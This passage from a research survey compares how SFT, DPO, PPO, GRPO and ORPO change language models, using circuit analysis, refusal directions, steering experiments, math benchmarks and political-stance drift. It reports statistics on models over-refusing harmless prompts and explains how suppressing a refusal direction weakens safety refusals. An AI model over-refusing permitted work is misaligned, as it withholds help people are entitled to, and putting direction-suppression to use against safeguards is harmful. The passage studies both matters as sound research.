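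The reinforcement learning model kept more heads even though its outputs were further from the original model's in KL divergence. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because its outputs stay close to the original model's, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning forgets less because it preserves circuits. The researchers identified the circuits on chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, but measured forgetting on other abilities, such as common sense and coding, which could depend on quite different heads.

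Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on math and extracted EAP-IG circuits every 100 steps. SFT added many heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. GRPO added fewer, which entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated. However, the SFT learning rate was 40 times as high, which could explain why its changes were larger and more lasting. The contrast was also weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO added many heads after step 500 and looked more like SFT. GRPO's learning rate there was 1/200 of SFT's, so some of the new heads may be noise from the circuit extraction method.

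### The same heads after different training

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) is the most careful of the three studies. It examines what a model does when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorized. For example, a model that follows the context should answer "Rome" if it is told that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asked where the tower is.

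The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five versions of GRPO, three of SFT and one of DPO. They ran six of these nine recipes with four random seeds each. They then tested each model on 1,089 facts that the starting model knew. Among answers that matched either the prompt or the memorized fact, they measured the share that matched the prompt. This share was 55.8% for the starting model.

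The important heads in each trained model are the eight, out of 336, that had the largest effect on this task when switched off one at a time. The gains below are averages over four seeds.

| Training | Gain in following the prompt (points) | Original top-8 heads recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | 0.6 | 8 |
| GRPO, with a prompt that stresses evidence | 1.7 | 8 |
| SFT without contradictions | 1.9 | 7 |
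| SFT with contradictions and irrelevant passages | 4.7 | 7 |
| SFT mostly on contradictions | 6.3 | 7 |
| DPO on contradictions | 9.2 | 7 |

The gains vary widely, but the top eight heads hardly change. Two random sets of eight heads would typically share none, but all four DPO seeds recovered seven of the original eight, and at 3 billion parameters every tested recipe recovered all eight. The single head that separates GRPO from the other methods at the smaller size is therefore a weak signature.

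Circuits for different tasks can overlap a lot, so Gupta and Gupta also ran the search on a task that required only memory. This search found none of the original eight heads. Switching off those eight reversed the model's preference on 84% of the contradiction questions but only 0.8% of the memory questions. This control makes the overlap more convincing than the overlap in the science-question study.

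Comparing the gains is not a fair test of the objectives, because DPO trained on 4,500 pairs that directly taught the model to follow the prompt, while four of the five GRPO versions trained on ordinary questions without contradictions. The fifth rewarded the model for following contradictory prompts, but it gained only 0.8 points in a single run. One likely reason for GRPO's small gains is that on about 61% of its training questions, all eight sampled answers earned essentially the same reward. The advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO still added almost nothing when it followed a short round of SFT.

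A second test subtracted a direction from the models' residual streams. The direction, computed before any training, was the average difference between the starting model's activations when it followed the prompt and when it followed its memory. Subtracting it from the DPO model lowered the rate of prompt-following answers to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% for a random direction of the same length. The effect was even larger in the model trained with SFT mostly on contradictions. These interventions used one seed each and also damaged the models' text.

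Subtracting a direction that controls context use would presumably reduce context use in the starting model too, so the effect of subtracting it doesn't prove that DPO worked through that direction. Adding the direction to the starting model is a better test, and this recovered 35% of DPO's gain at the largest strength without notable side effects, which leaves most of the gain unexplained.

### Same heads, different weighting

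These results are compatible if training mostly changes how much the model uses its existing components. Suppose that four heads contribute to a behavior, and that training either amplifies the strongest two or slightly reorders the weakest two:

| Head | Before | Amplified | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Amplification nearly doubles the average strength, from 3.5 to 6.5, but doesn't change the ranking, so a measure like Zhang and colleagues' would detect it and a list of the top heads would not. Reordering leaves the average unchanged but replaces C with D in a circuit of the top three heads, even though the model works almost the same as before. A list of only the top two heads would miss both changes. Circuits that include half of a model's heads are especially sensitive to reordering because many of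 their heads are near the cutoff.

Earlier work on SFT found that fine-tuned models reused most of the original circuit and added heads to it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified 72 heads that Llama-7B uses to remember which object is in which box. These heads alone matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. In two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, the same heads alone reached 72% and 73%, so they had become better at the task. The full fine-tuned models reached 82%, however, and a new search found circuits of about 175 heads that included most of the original 72.

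Reinforcement learning can also reverse what an existing head does. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies models that start to reason at length after reinforcement learning, even when the prompt turns reasoning off. Copying the output of a single head from the trained model into the original produced 37% to 56% of the internal shift toward reasoning, depending on the model's size. In the original model, the same heads had helped keep reasoning off, so a list of important heads would look the same before and after training.

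The connections between heads may change more than the heads do. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on arithmetic and found that the circuits' edges changed two to three times as much as their nodes (*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*). Part of this gap would appear even if the changes were random, because a node leaves a circuit only when it loses all its edges.

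Each of the three comparisons would miss other changes too:

- Zhang and colleagues can't detect work moving between heads in the same layer, because they treat the whole layer's attention as one node. They also leave out problems that a model learned to solve during the further training.
- Rojas Nunez and colleagues count a head as either in the circuit or out of it, so a head that becomes twice as important looks unchanged. They also don't examine the MLP blocks.
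- Gupta and Gupta would miss many small changes outside the top eight heads, like the ones that explained most of DPO's effect on toxicity. Switching off one head at a time can also hide heads that cover for each other.

If objectives leave a fingerprint in circuits, it is therefore more likely to be in the strength of the connections than in the list of heads. Gupta and Gupta's models would be useful for testing this because they include several seeds of GRPO, SFT and DPO from the same checkpoint. Measuring connection strengths in those models would show whether the gap between PPO or GRPO and DPO is larger than the variation between seeds, although the recipes would still differ in their data.

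## Does refusal work differently after different objectives?

A main goal of safety training is to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers can measure much of this behavior as a direction in the residual stream. They can compare this direction across models trained with different objectives to see whether the objectives produce refusal in the same way.

### How to compute a refusal direction

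Researchers run a model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $S$ of harmless ones. For each request $x$ they save the residual stream vector $h^l(x)$ at layer $l$, usually at a token just before the reply begins. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h^l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} h^l(x)$$

Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being requests in English. If the vectors had two entries and averaged (5, 1) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones, the refusal direction would be (3, 0).

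Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that strengthening this direction makes chat models refuse even harmless requests, and suppressing it makes them refuse fewer harmful ones. The direction therefore influences refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

But the calculation sorts requests by their content, not by whether the model refused them. This makes little difference in a chat model that refuses nearly every harmful request. A pretrained model seldom refuses, though, so its "refusal direction" may mostly reflect the difference in topic. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, a study of questions that an image can't answer. They subtracted the average activation for questions the model had answered from the average for similar questions it had refused.

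### More than one direction

Refusal also involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information, and of requests that treat the model as a person. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals due to missing information or abilities.

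Strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. At the reported strength, each direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. But the wording of the refusals differed. One direction led the model to point out that it isn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoder features, some shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to a style or subject.

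Differences in training data complicate any comparison of objectives. Two models can have quite different refusal directions because they learned to phrase refusals differently, even if the decision to refuse works the same way in both.

### SFT, reasoning chains and ORPO

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* gives the most detailed comparison of refusal mechanisms across objectives. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first was SFT on example responses. The second was also SFT, but each safety example included reasoning by GPT-4o about whether the request was harmful. The third was ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. The Llama and Gemma models had only been pretrained before this. Qwen3-8B had apparently already been post-trained, because the researchers describe it as a reasoning model and could switch its thinking mode on and off.

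They measured harmful compliance on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which covers direct requests and six kinds of attack. They measured over-refusal on 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

| Model and training | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
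| Llama, before training | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, before training | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, before training | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
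| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO did better than plain SFT on all three measures in all three models. The ORPO-trained models complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones.

ORPO's training data differed from SFT's in both size and make-up, although the paper says it held the data fixed. Both kinds of SFT used 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were ordinary instructions and 4,000 came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so it used 11,179 prompts built from BeaverTails. This gave it nearly three times as many safety examples and apparently no ordinary instructions. With the settings listed for Llama and Gemma, ORPO also trained for fewer steps, about 260 compared with about 470 for SFT.

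The additional safety examples could explain ORPO's lower harmful compliance. They less easily explain its lower over-refusal, because training on safety data alone would normally make a model more cautious. Perhaps the rejected responses helped the models learn which requests to refuse. SFT on the preferred responses from ORPO's own dataset would test this.

ORPO may also have made the models less capable, as it did in two of the three models that Sinha and colleagues trained. On 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions, the Llama model scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT (guessing would give 25%). Gemma and Qwen also scored lower after ORPO. A model that has lost some of its knowledge may give less useful answers to harmful requests too. However, the scores are noisy, because two measurements of the same unsteered Qwen ORPO model differed by 7.5 points.

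### Reasoning chains changed the direction more than the preference loss did

Nguyen and colleagues computed refusal directions at every layer, using the same 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for all models. SFT, ORPO and SFT with reasoning each shifted the direction from the starting model's, and each produced a different direction. In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning.

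The two SFT models share a loss and differ only in whether their examples include reasoning. That difference separated them more than adding a preference term to the loss separated ORPO from SFT, so the loss function doesn't seem to have mattered most. ORPO's loss includes an SFT term, which probably accounts for some of its similarity to SFT. DPO has no such term, so it might have produced a direction less like SFT's, but the study didn't include DPO.

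In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in the later layers (angles of about 37 and 44 degrees). The choice of prompts doesn't explain a gap this large, because the similarity stayed above 0.9 when the researchers recomputed Gemma's directions from random samples of the prompts. But they trained each model only once, so two SFT runs with different seeds might differ as much.

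They also measured the length of the refusal direction relative to the average length of the activations. A large ratio at a layer means the model strongly separates harmful from harmless prompts there.

| Training | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and ORPO | peak at layers 22–27 | ORPO rises further in late layers | peak at layers 22–30 |
| SFT with reasoning | gradual rise | two clusters, at layers 24–26 and 36–37 | gradual rise |

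The gradual rise could partly come from measuring too early. A model trained on reasoning chains writes out its reasoning before it refuses or complies, so the outcome may not be settled by the end of the prompt, where researchers usually save the activations. This is a weaker explanation for Llama, which often refused direct harmful requests without any visible reasoning but still showed the gradual rise. For Qwen, the researchers also turned thinking mode on for the reasoning version and off for the other two, so the versions differed in more than their training.

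### Attention heads or MLP blocks?

Nguyen and colleagues also used activation patching to measure how much individual attention heads and MLP blocks affect refusal. They swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts and scored the change. A score of 1 means that the swap fully switched the model's preference between refusing and complying, while negative scores mark components that work against refusal.

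In Llama, attention heads mattered less to refusal, and MLP blocks more, after SFT with reasoning or ORPO than after plain SFT. After plain SFT, the strongest component was an attention head that worked against refusal, with a score of −0.33. The same head scored −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After SFT with reasoning, one MLP block dominated with a score of 0.90, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLP blocks.

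The other two model families didn't follow this pattern. Gemma's components all contributed about equally after SFT and ORPO, with scores between 0.24 and 0.47, and only SFT with reasoning made a few MLP blocks dominant. In Qwen, MLP blocks mattered most after all three kinds of training. An investigator therefore couldn't tell whether refusal that depended mainly on MLP blocks was caused by the objective, the reasoning data or the model family.

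The rankings of individual components also varied in reliability. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new rankings for the Gemma ORPO model had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the original. A low correlation is expected when all the components have similar scores, but it means that the order of Gemma's top components carries little information. Repeating the evaluation also changed some results, with the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint switching from refusing to answering on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

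### The three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety training should have three properties, and that none of their methods provides all of them:

- Refusal shouldn't depend on a few fragile components.
- Pushing the model toward refusal shouldn't reduce its general abilities.
- Small, local changes to the model should be enough to correct its safety behavior.

They tested the second property by adding the refusal direction to the models' activations. The results depended mostly on the model family. In Llama, accuracy on the knowledge questions fell to 4% or less after all three kinds of training, while in Gemma it hardly changed after any of them.

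Even this difference between model families may come from how strong the push was. Joad and colleagues used a push 40 times as large in Gemma 2 as in Llama 3 to make the models refuse nearly everything, presumably because Gemma's activations are much larger. Nguyen and colleagues used the same range of strengths for every family, so they may have disturbed Llama far more than Gemma.

Reasoning data seemed to make refusal easier to strengthen in Gemma but harder in Qwen. In Gemma, adding the direction at the layers where it was largest lowered harmful compliance by 18.8 points in the model trained with reasoning and by 8 points in the SFT model. In Qwen, it lowered harmful compliance by only 1.6 points after SFT with reasoning and by 27.2 points after SFT alone.

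The case against ORPO is mainly about over-refusal, which the paper says is highest in Gemma after ORPO. But plain SFT caused more over-refusal than ORPO in every family, including Gemma (36.0% against 31.6%). The trade-off fairly describes these nine models, but with one run each and large differences between families, it isn't yet evidence of a general limit on what the objectives can achieve.

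### What carries over from the pretrained model?

Refusal may be easier for post-training to change than other behaviors. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with two models trained from it, the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint and Meta's Instruct model, in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They computed a refusal direction and a truthfulness direction for each model. The truthfulness direction is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

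The truthfulness direction carried over almost completely from the pretrained model to its two descendants. A probe based on the pretrained direction classified statements in the descendants about as well as probes based on their own directions. The accuracies differed by less than 4 percentage points on all six test sets, and the pretrained direction was often slightly better. The pretrained direction also worked as well as the descendants' own directions for switching their answers between "true" and "false".

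The pretrained refusal direction had a low cosine similarity with those of both descendants. Du and colleagues then added each direction to the models' activations and counted how often they refused harmless requests:

| Direction added | Refusals by the SFT model | Refusals by the Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| From the pretrained model | 85% | 8% |
| From the SFT model | 100% | 98% |
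| From the Instruct model | – | 100% |

The pretrained direction barely worked in the Instruct model but worked quite well in the SFT model, despite the low cosine similarity. Evidently, directions that point different ways can have similar effects, as Joad and colleagues also found. But suppressing the pretrained direction had little effect on refusals of harmful requests, which stayed at 99% in the SFT model and fell only from 98% to 95% in the Instruct model.

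These results show that post-training changes refusal more than truthfulness, but they don't show that preference training changes refusal differently from SFT. The Instruct model wasn't trained from the Tulu SFT checkpoint, and Meta used different data. The pretrained model also refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its refusal direction may mostly have reflected harmful topics. Running the same test on Tulu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints would isolate the effect of DPO.

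### How far apart do harmful and harmless requests lie?

The length of the refusal direction is the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Several researchers have asked whether some objectives increase this distance more than others.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied this in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with a piece of text, and some combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". The researchers then used SFT, DPO and unlearning to teach the model to answer unsafe inputs with a special null token. (Unlearning here means lowering the loss on good responses while raising it on bad ones.)

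They measured whether the activation $a(x)$ for an input lies closer to the safe average $\mu_S$ or the unsafe average $\mu_U$:

$$\tau(x) = \|a(x)-\mu_U\| - \|a(x)-\mu_S\|$$

The value is positive for inputs nearer the safe average and negative for inputs nearer the unsafe one. All three methods separated safe from unsafe inputs, especially in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning did so more than SFT. This fits the theory, since unlearning, like DPO, lowers the probability of bad responses.

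The mechanism was otherwise much the same. Under each method, the change in the MLP weights acted mainly on unsafe inputs and moved their activations in directions that the original weights had hardly used. Jain and colleagues also scaled up the SFT weight change beyond what training had produced, which made the model considerably more resistant to attacks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. This suggests that SFT had moved toward a solution similar to DPO's, but not as far.

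A higher learning rate also increases the separation. DPO at a rate of $10^{-4}$ separated the inputs more than DPO at $10^{-5}$, so a large separation could come from either the objective or the learning rate. The researchers found the separation in released Llama chat models too, but they compared the methods only in the artificial language.

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why the separation appears. A divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and one way to estimate it is to search for a function that distinguishes samples of one from samples of the other. The paper shows that training with a preference loss amounts to such a search, where one distribution contains the safe or preferred responses and the other contains the harmful or rejected ones.

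According to Haldar and colleagues, KTO estimates the total variation distance, a related method called binary classifier optimization (BCO) estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and DPO estimates a third divergence. They also propose a new loss, KLDO, based on the KL divergence.

These divergences give different numbers for the same pair of distributions. Suppose refusals make up 90% of the responses in one distribution and 10% in the other. The total variation distance is 0.8, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.37 and the KL divergence is 1.76. But a larger number doesn't mean that the model's activations end up farther apart. The theory explains why all of these losses should separate harmful from harmless prompts, but is much less clear about how far each one should separate them.

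In Haldar and colleagues' experiments, every method separated safe from harmful prompts to some degree, and models with more separation resisted attacks better. Separation was greater with compliance–refusal data, where the preferred response answers a safe prompt or refuses a harmful one, than with ordinary preference data. This makes sense, because a model can learn to match the preferred responses in compliance–refusal data only by working out which prompts are harmful. In ordinary preference data, the better response may just be clearer or more polite.

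*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. It proves that the whole family of divergence-based objectives can steadily improve the expected reward, but notes that the choice of divergence may affect training when data is limited.

### How often do models refuse after each objective?

Two studies from October 2026 compared refusal rates after SFT and DPO, but neither examined the trained models' internals. Suresh and colleagues used four objectives to train three visual question-answering models to decline questions that can't be answered from the image, then tested them on 900 new questions of this kind.

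| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| SFT | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

SFT and ORPO had nearly the same effect, which matches the similarity of their refusal directions in Nguyen and colleagues' models. Both losses directly raise the probability of the example refusals, while DPO and SimPO only raise it relative to the rejected answers. DPO and SimPO are also commonly trained with a lower learning rate, which could produce the same difference between the two pairs of methods. Qwen is an exception under either explanation, since DPO raised its refusal rate almost as much as SFT did.

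Models with high refusal rates didn't always refuse clearly. Up to 33% of the responses from the ORPO models and 31% of those from the SFT models combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. None of the trained models refused a simple request to describe an image, so they had not learned to refuse everything.

The other study concerns safety refusals in Hausa, a major West African language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on 3,000 examples that people had corrected by hand, and then with DPO. All versions refused all 500 harmful test prompts, including the version without any Hausa training, which often failed to produce coherent Hausa at all. The other measures did vary:

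| | Before training | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals of harmless prompts | 0.096 | 0.405 | 0.110 |
| Helpfulness on harmless prompts | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.255 |
| Language quality of refusals | 0.021 | 0.238 | 0.023 |

SFT made the refusals more fluent but caused many false ones. Adding 7,000 machine-translated SFT examples lowered the false refusal rate from 0.405 to 0.245. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns how to refuse in Hausa from SFT and when to refuse from DPO.

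The DPO model is almost identical to the untrained model on all three measures, so DPO may instead have reversed most of what SFT had taught. A technical error could also produce this result, for example if the researchers had loaded the DPO adapter onto the original model without the SFT changes. Comparing the DPO model's weights and refusal direction with those of the other two models would show whether DPO improved the SFT model's judgment or returned the model to its starting point.

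## Do models trained with different preference objectives behave differently?

Refusal is only one of the behaviors that preference training can change. By 2024, researchers had a fairly settled view of the rest: reinforcement learning produced better models than simpler methods did, at some cost in variety. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the stages of RLHF and found that PPO models handled prompts unlike their training data better than SFT models did. But when they sampled several answers to the same prompt, the PPO models' answers were more alike. (The result on unfamiliar prompts is now in dispute, since SFT on well-mixed data can generalize better than reinforcement learning, as *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports.)

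*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods by training a 13-billion-parameter SFT model with each on five preference datasets. PPO had the higher average over 11 benchmarks on all five, but only by 0.7 points overall. Coding was the only category in which PPO won all five comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. PPO also led by 2.3 points in safety, but almost all of that lead came from Chatbot Arena, a dataset of votes by volunteers. Training on it made the DPO model much less safe and the PPO model somewhat less safe. PPO was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The dataset mattered more than the method, since DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

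Ivison and colleagues also noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, even without an example in the prompt. An observer could spot that difference more easily than a gap of 0.7 points.

### Math scores at four model sizes

Li's March 2026 study is much larger, with about 240 training runs. Li used GSM8K's training problems to compare eight methods on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts, while SFT used the dataset's reference solutions. The table gives accuracy on the 1,319 test problems, and dashes mark runs Li did not do.

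| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.56% | 31.16% | 10.69% | 75.82% |
| SFT | 33.97% | 54.36% | 18.35% | 76.42% |
| DPO | 33.97% | 49.08% | 14.44% | 83.85% |
| IPO | 34.50% | 52.24% | – | 81.35% |
| KTO | 33.81% | 51.15% | 15.31% | 80.21% |
| SimPO | 26.08% | 38.67% | 6.90% | 85.82% |
| GRPO | 32.45% | 58.00% | – | – |

(Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, so a change to the loss can certainly matter when it makes training fail.)

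SFT beat all four offline preference losses at 1.5 billion parameters, with SimPO last, but at 7 billion SimPO came first and SFT last.

Formatting explains part of this reversal, because these scores count only answers in the expected format. That is also why the 3-billion-parameter model seems to do so badly; a more lenient score gives it 62.9% before training. At 7 billion parameters, lenient scoring puts DPO first with 85.0% and SimPO fourth with 81.0%, just ahead of SFT with 80.3%. SimPO's rise to the top therefore came mostly from well-formatted answers, but DPO overtook SFT under both scoring methods.

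The 7-billion-parameter results also rest on very few runs. Li found that a software bug had put the training data in the same order under every random seed, so most of the repeated runs were identical. Fixing the bug at 1.5 billion parameters lowered DPO's score from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. Li didn't repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs with the bug fixed, and SimPO's lead over DPO there is only 2 points.

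The scores of DPO and IPO broadly fit the prediction that the two would be hard to tell apart. IPO led by 0.5 points (seven problems) at the smallest size and by 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but trailed by 2.5 points at 7 billion. At 1.5 billion, all three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, and a split this clean would happen by chance one time in ten. Even if that gap is real, it changes sign with model size, so it can't identify either loss.

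### Did any variant of DPO beat the original?

Li also trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, at 1.5 billion parameters with five seeds each. The original averaged 49.8%. Only SimPO differed significantly from it, scoring 11.5 points lower.

Li estimates from results like these that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size. The evidence doesn't support a number that small. Li corrected for 19 comparisons, and DPO's scores varied by more than 2 points between seeds, so an equally variable alternative would have had to beat DPO by about 6 points to count as significant. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points wasn't significant, but ORPO may well be better than DPO on this task, perhaps because of its SFT term, since SFT did well at this size. The variation between seeds is also hard to interpret, because for 12 of the 20 versions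 the final training loss was identical under all five seeds but the reported accuracies differed.

At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst methods differed by 19.3 points on the training task, but by only 0.47 points on general reasoning tests and 0.54 points on the harder problems of MATH. The MATH spread is smaller than the sampling error of a single score, so the order of the methods there is not meaningful. On the general tests, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one. These models scored alike because none of them had moved far from the starting point, so the results provide little evidence about what longer or broader training would do.

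All of these models belong to one family and were trained on one kind of math problem. Li trained all the weights in models of up to 3 billion parameters but used LoRA at 7 billion, and ran GRPO only at the two smallest sizes. LoRA made no detectable difference at 3 billion parameters, so model size is the likelier cause of the reversal, but only training all the weights at 7 billion could settle this.

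### Which stage sets a model's values?

Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions instead of ability. They put 550 questions to each model, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, and sampled five responses per question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each response supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. (Its labels agreed with the researchers' own judgment in 92% of a sample of 100.) Averaging over a topic gives a value $v(s)$ for each stance $s$, and the "drift magnitude" is the change over a stage of training:

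$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(s) - v_{\text{before}}(s)$$

If support for immigration rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the drift magnitude is 0.15. A second measure, "drift time", is the share of training that passes before a stance gets close to its highest or lowest value.

They began with SFT on four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, and 72% of its examples on these topics are neutral, often because the chatbot declined to give an opinion. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67% of its examples are supportive. The models quickly picked up the stances in their data. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.38, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

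Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that preference training on the usual datasets rarely changes them. They say this is because the preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and a second common dataset mostly take the same stance and differ in style, so the pairs contain little information about values. However, some changes after training on UltraFeedback were sizable. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27, both more than SFT on Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

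### PPO, DPO and SimPO on opposing answers

To create preference data, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive responses as preferred in some runs and the opposing responses as preferred in others. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained, averaged over the 11 topics.

| Starting model | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
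|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B after WildChat | support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3B after WildChat | oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3B after Alpaca | support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3B after Alpaca | oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

(The paper prints exactly the same drift magnitudes for Qwen after Alpaca. One set must be a mistake, so the last two rows may really belong to Qwen.)

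Bhatia and colleagues describe PPO as preserving the stances learned in SFT, DPO as amplifying the preferred stance, and SimPO as making modest changes. This fits the models fine-tuned on WildChat, but after SFT on Alpaca, PPO moved the model further toward opposition than DPO did. They also argue that DPO works best when the SFT model already leans toward the preferred stance, as with support for immigration. Across all 11 topics, though, DPO moved the Llama model slightly further toward opposition than toward support.

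DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could explain most of its lead. Bhatia and colleagues instead attribute SimPO's smaller effect to its target margin, arguing that the training signal fades quickly once the preferred response is ahead by that margin. That explanation is doubtful because SimPO's loss is logistic, like DPO's, so the signal fades gradually, and changing the margin made little difference in their own tests.

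PPO and SimPO make a better comparison because they used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. SimPO had the larger effect when models fine-tuned on WildChat were trained to be supportive, and PPO had a far larger effect when the model fine-tuned on Alpaca was trained to oppose. This may be because PPO can reinforce only answers the model already produces, and a model that learned to stay neutral from WildChat seldom writes an opposing answer. PPO also caused more drift when the KL penalty was weaker. The objective seems to affect a model's values here, but which objective has the larger effect depends on the SFT data.

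### Why the loss can matter for values and barely matter for test scores

A test score can hide a large change in a model's output probabilities. Li graded one answer per problem, generated by always picking the most probable next token, so a model that solves a math problem in 60% of its samples and one that solves it in 95% could well get the same mark. Bhatia and colleagues averaged the stances of several sampled responses, so a change from 60% to 95% support would count as a drift of 0.35. A loss that shifts the probabilities further in the same direction would therefore change their measure long before it changed many of Li's marks.

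Math problems also have right answers, and every objective in Li's study rewarded correct solutions in some form, so all of them pushed the model toward similar behavior. The opinion questions have no correct answers, and the model can end up anywhere between its old stance and the preferred one. Its final position depends on how strongly the objective favors the preferred stance, how large the penalty is for diverging from the reference model, and how long training lasts.

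But the contrast between values and test scores partly reflects whether the models were trained on the behavior being measured. Li's methods differed widely on the task used for training, and the stances moved most when the preference pairs were about those stances. The methods scored almost the same on tests that had little to do with the training data.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, found something similar for summaries. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. With Llama-3.1-8B trained using SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO or GRPO, a judge model preferred the summaries to the human reference 35–59% of the time, depending on the objective. When they instead trained on news articles, with a larger model's summaries as the preferred responses, the range narrowed to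 79–83%. The objective mattered much more when the model had to extrapolate to news articles than when it was trained on examples of how to summarize them. Training on the larger model's summaries also made the outputs much more alike, a problem known as mode collapse.

### Variety and safety

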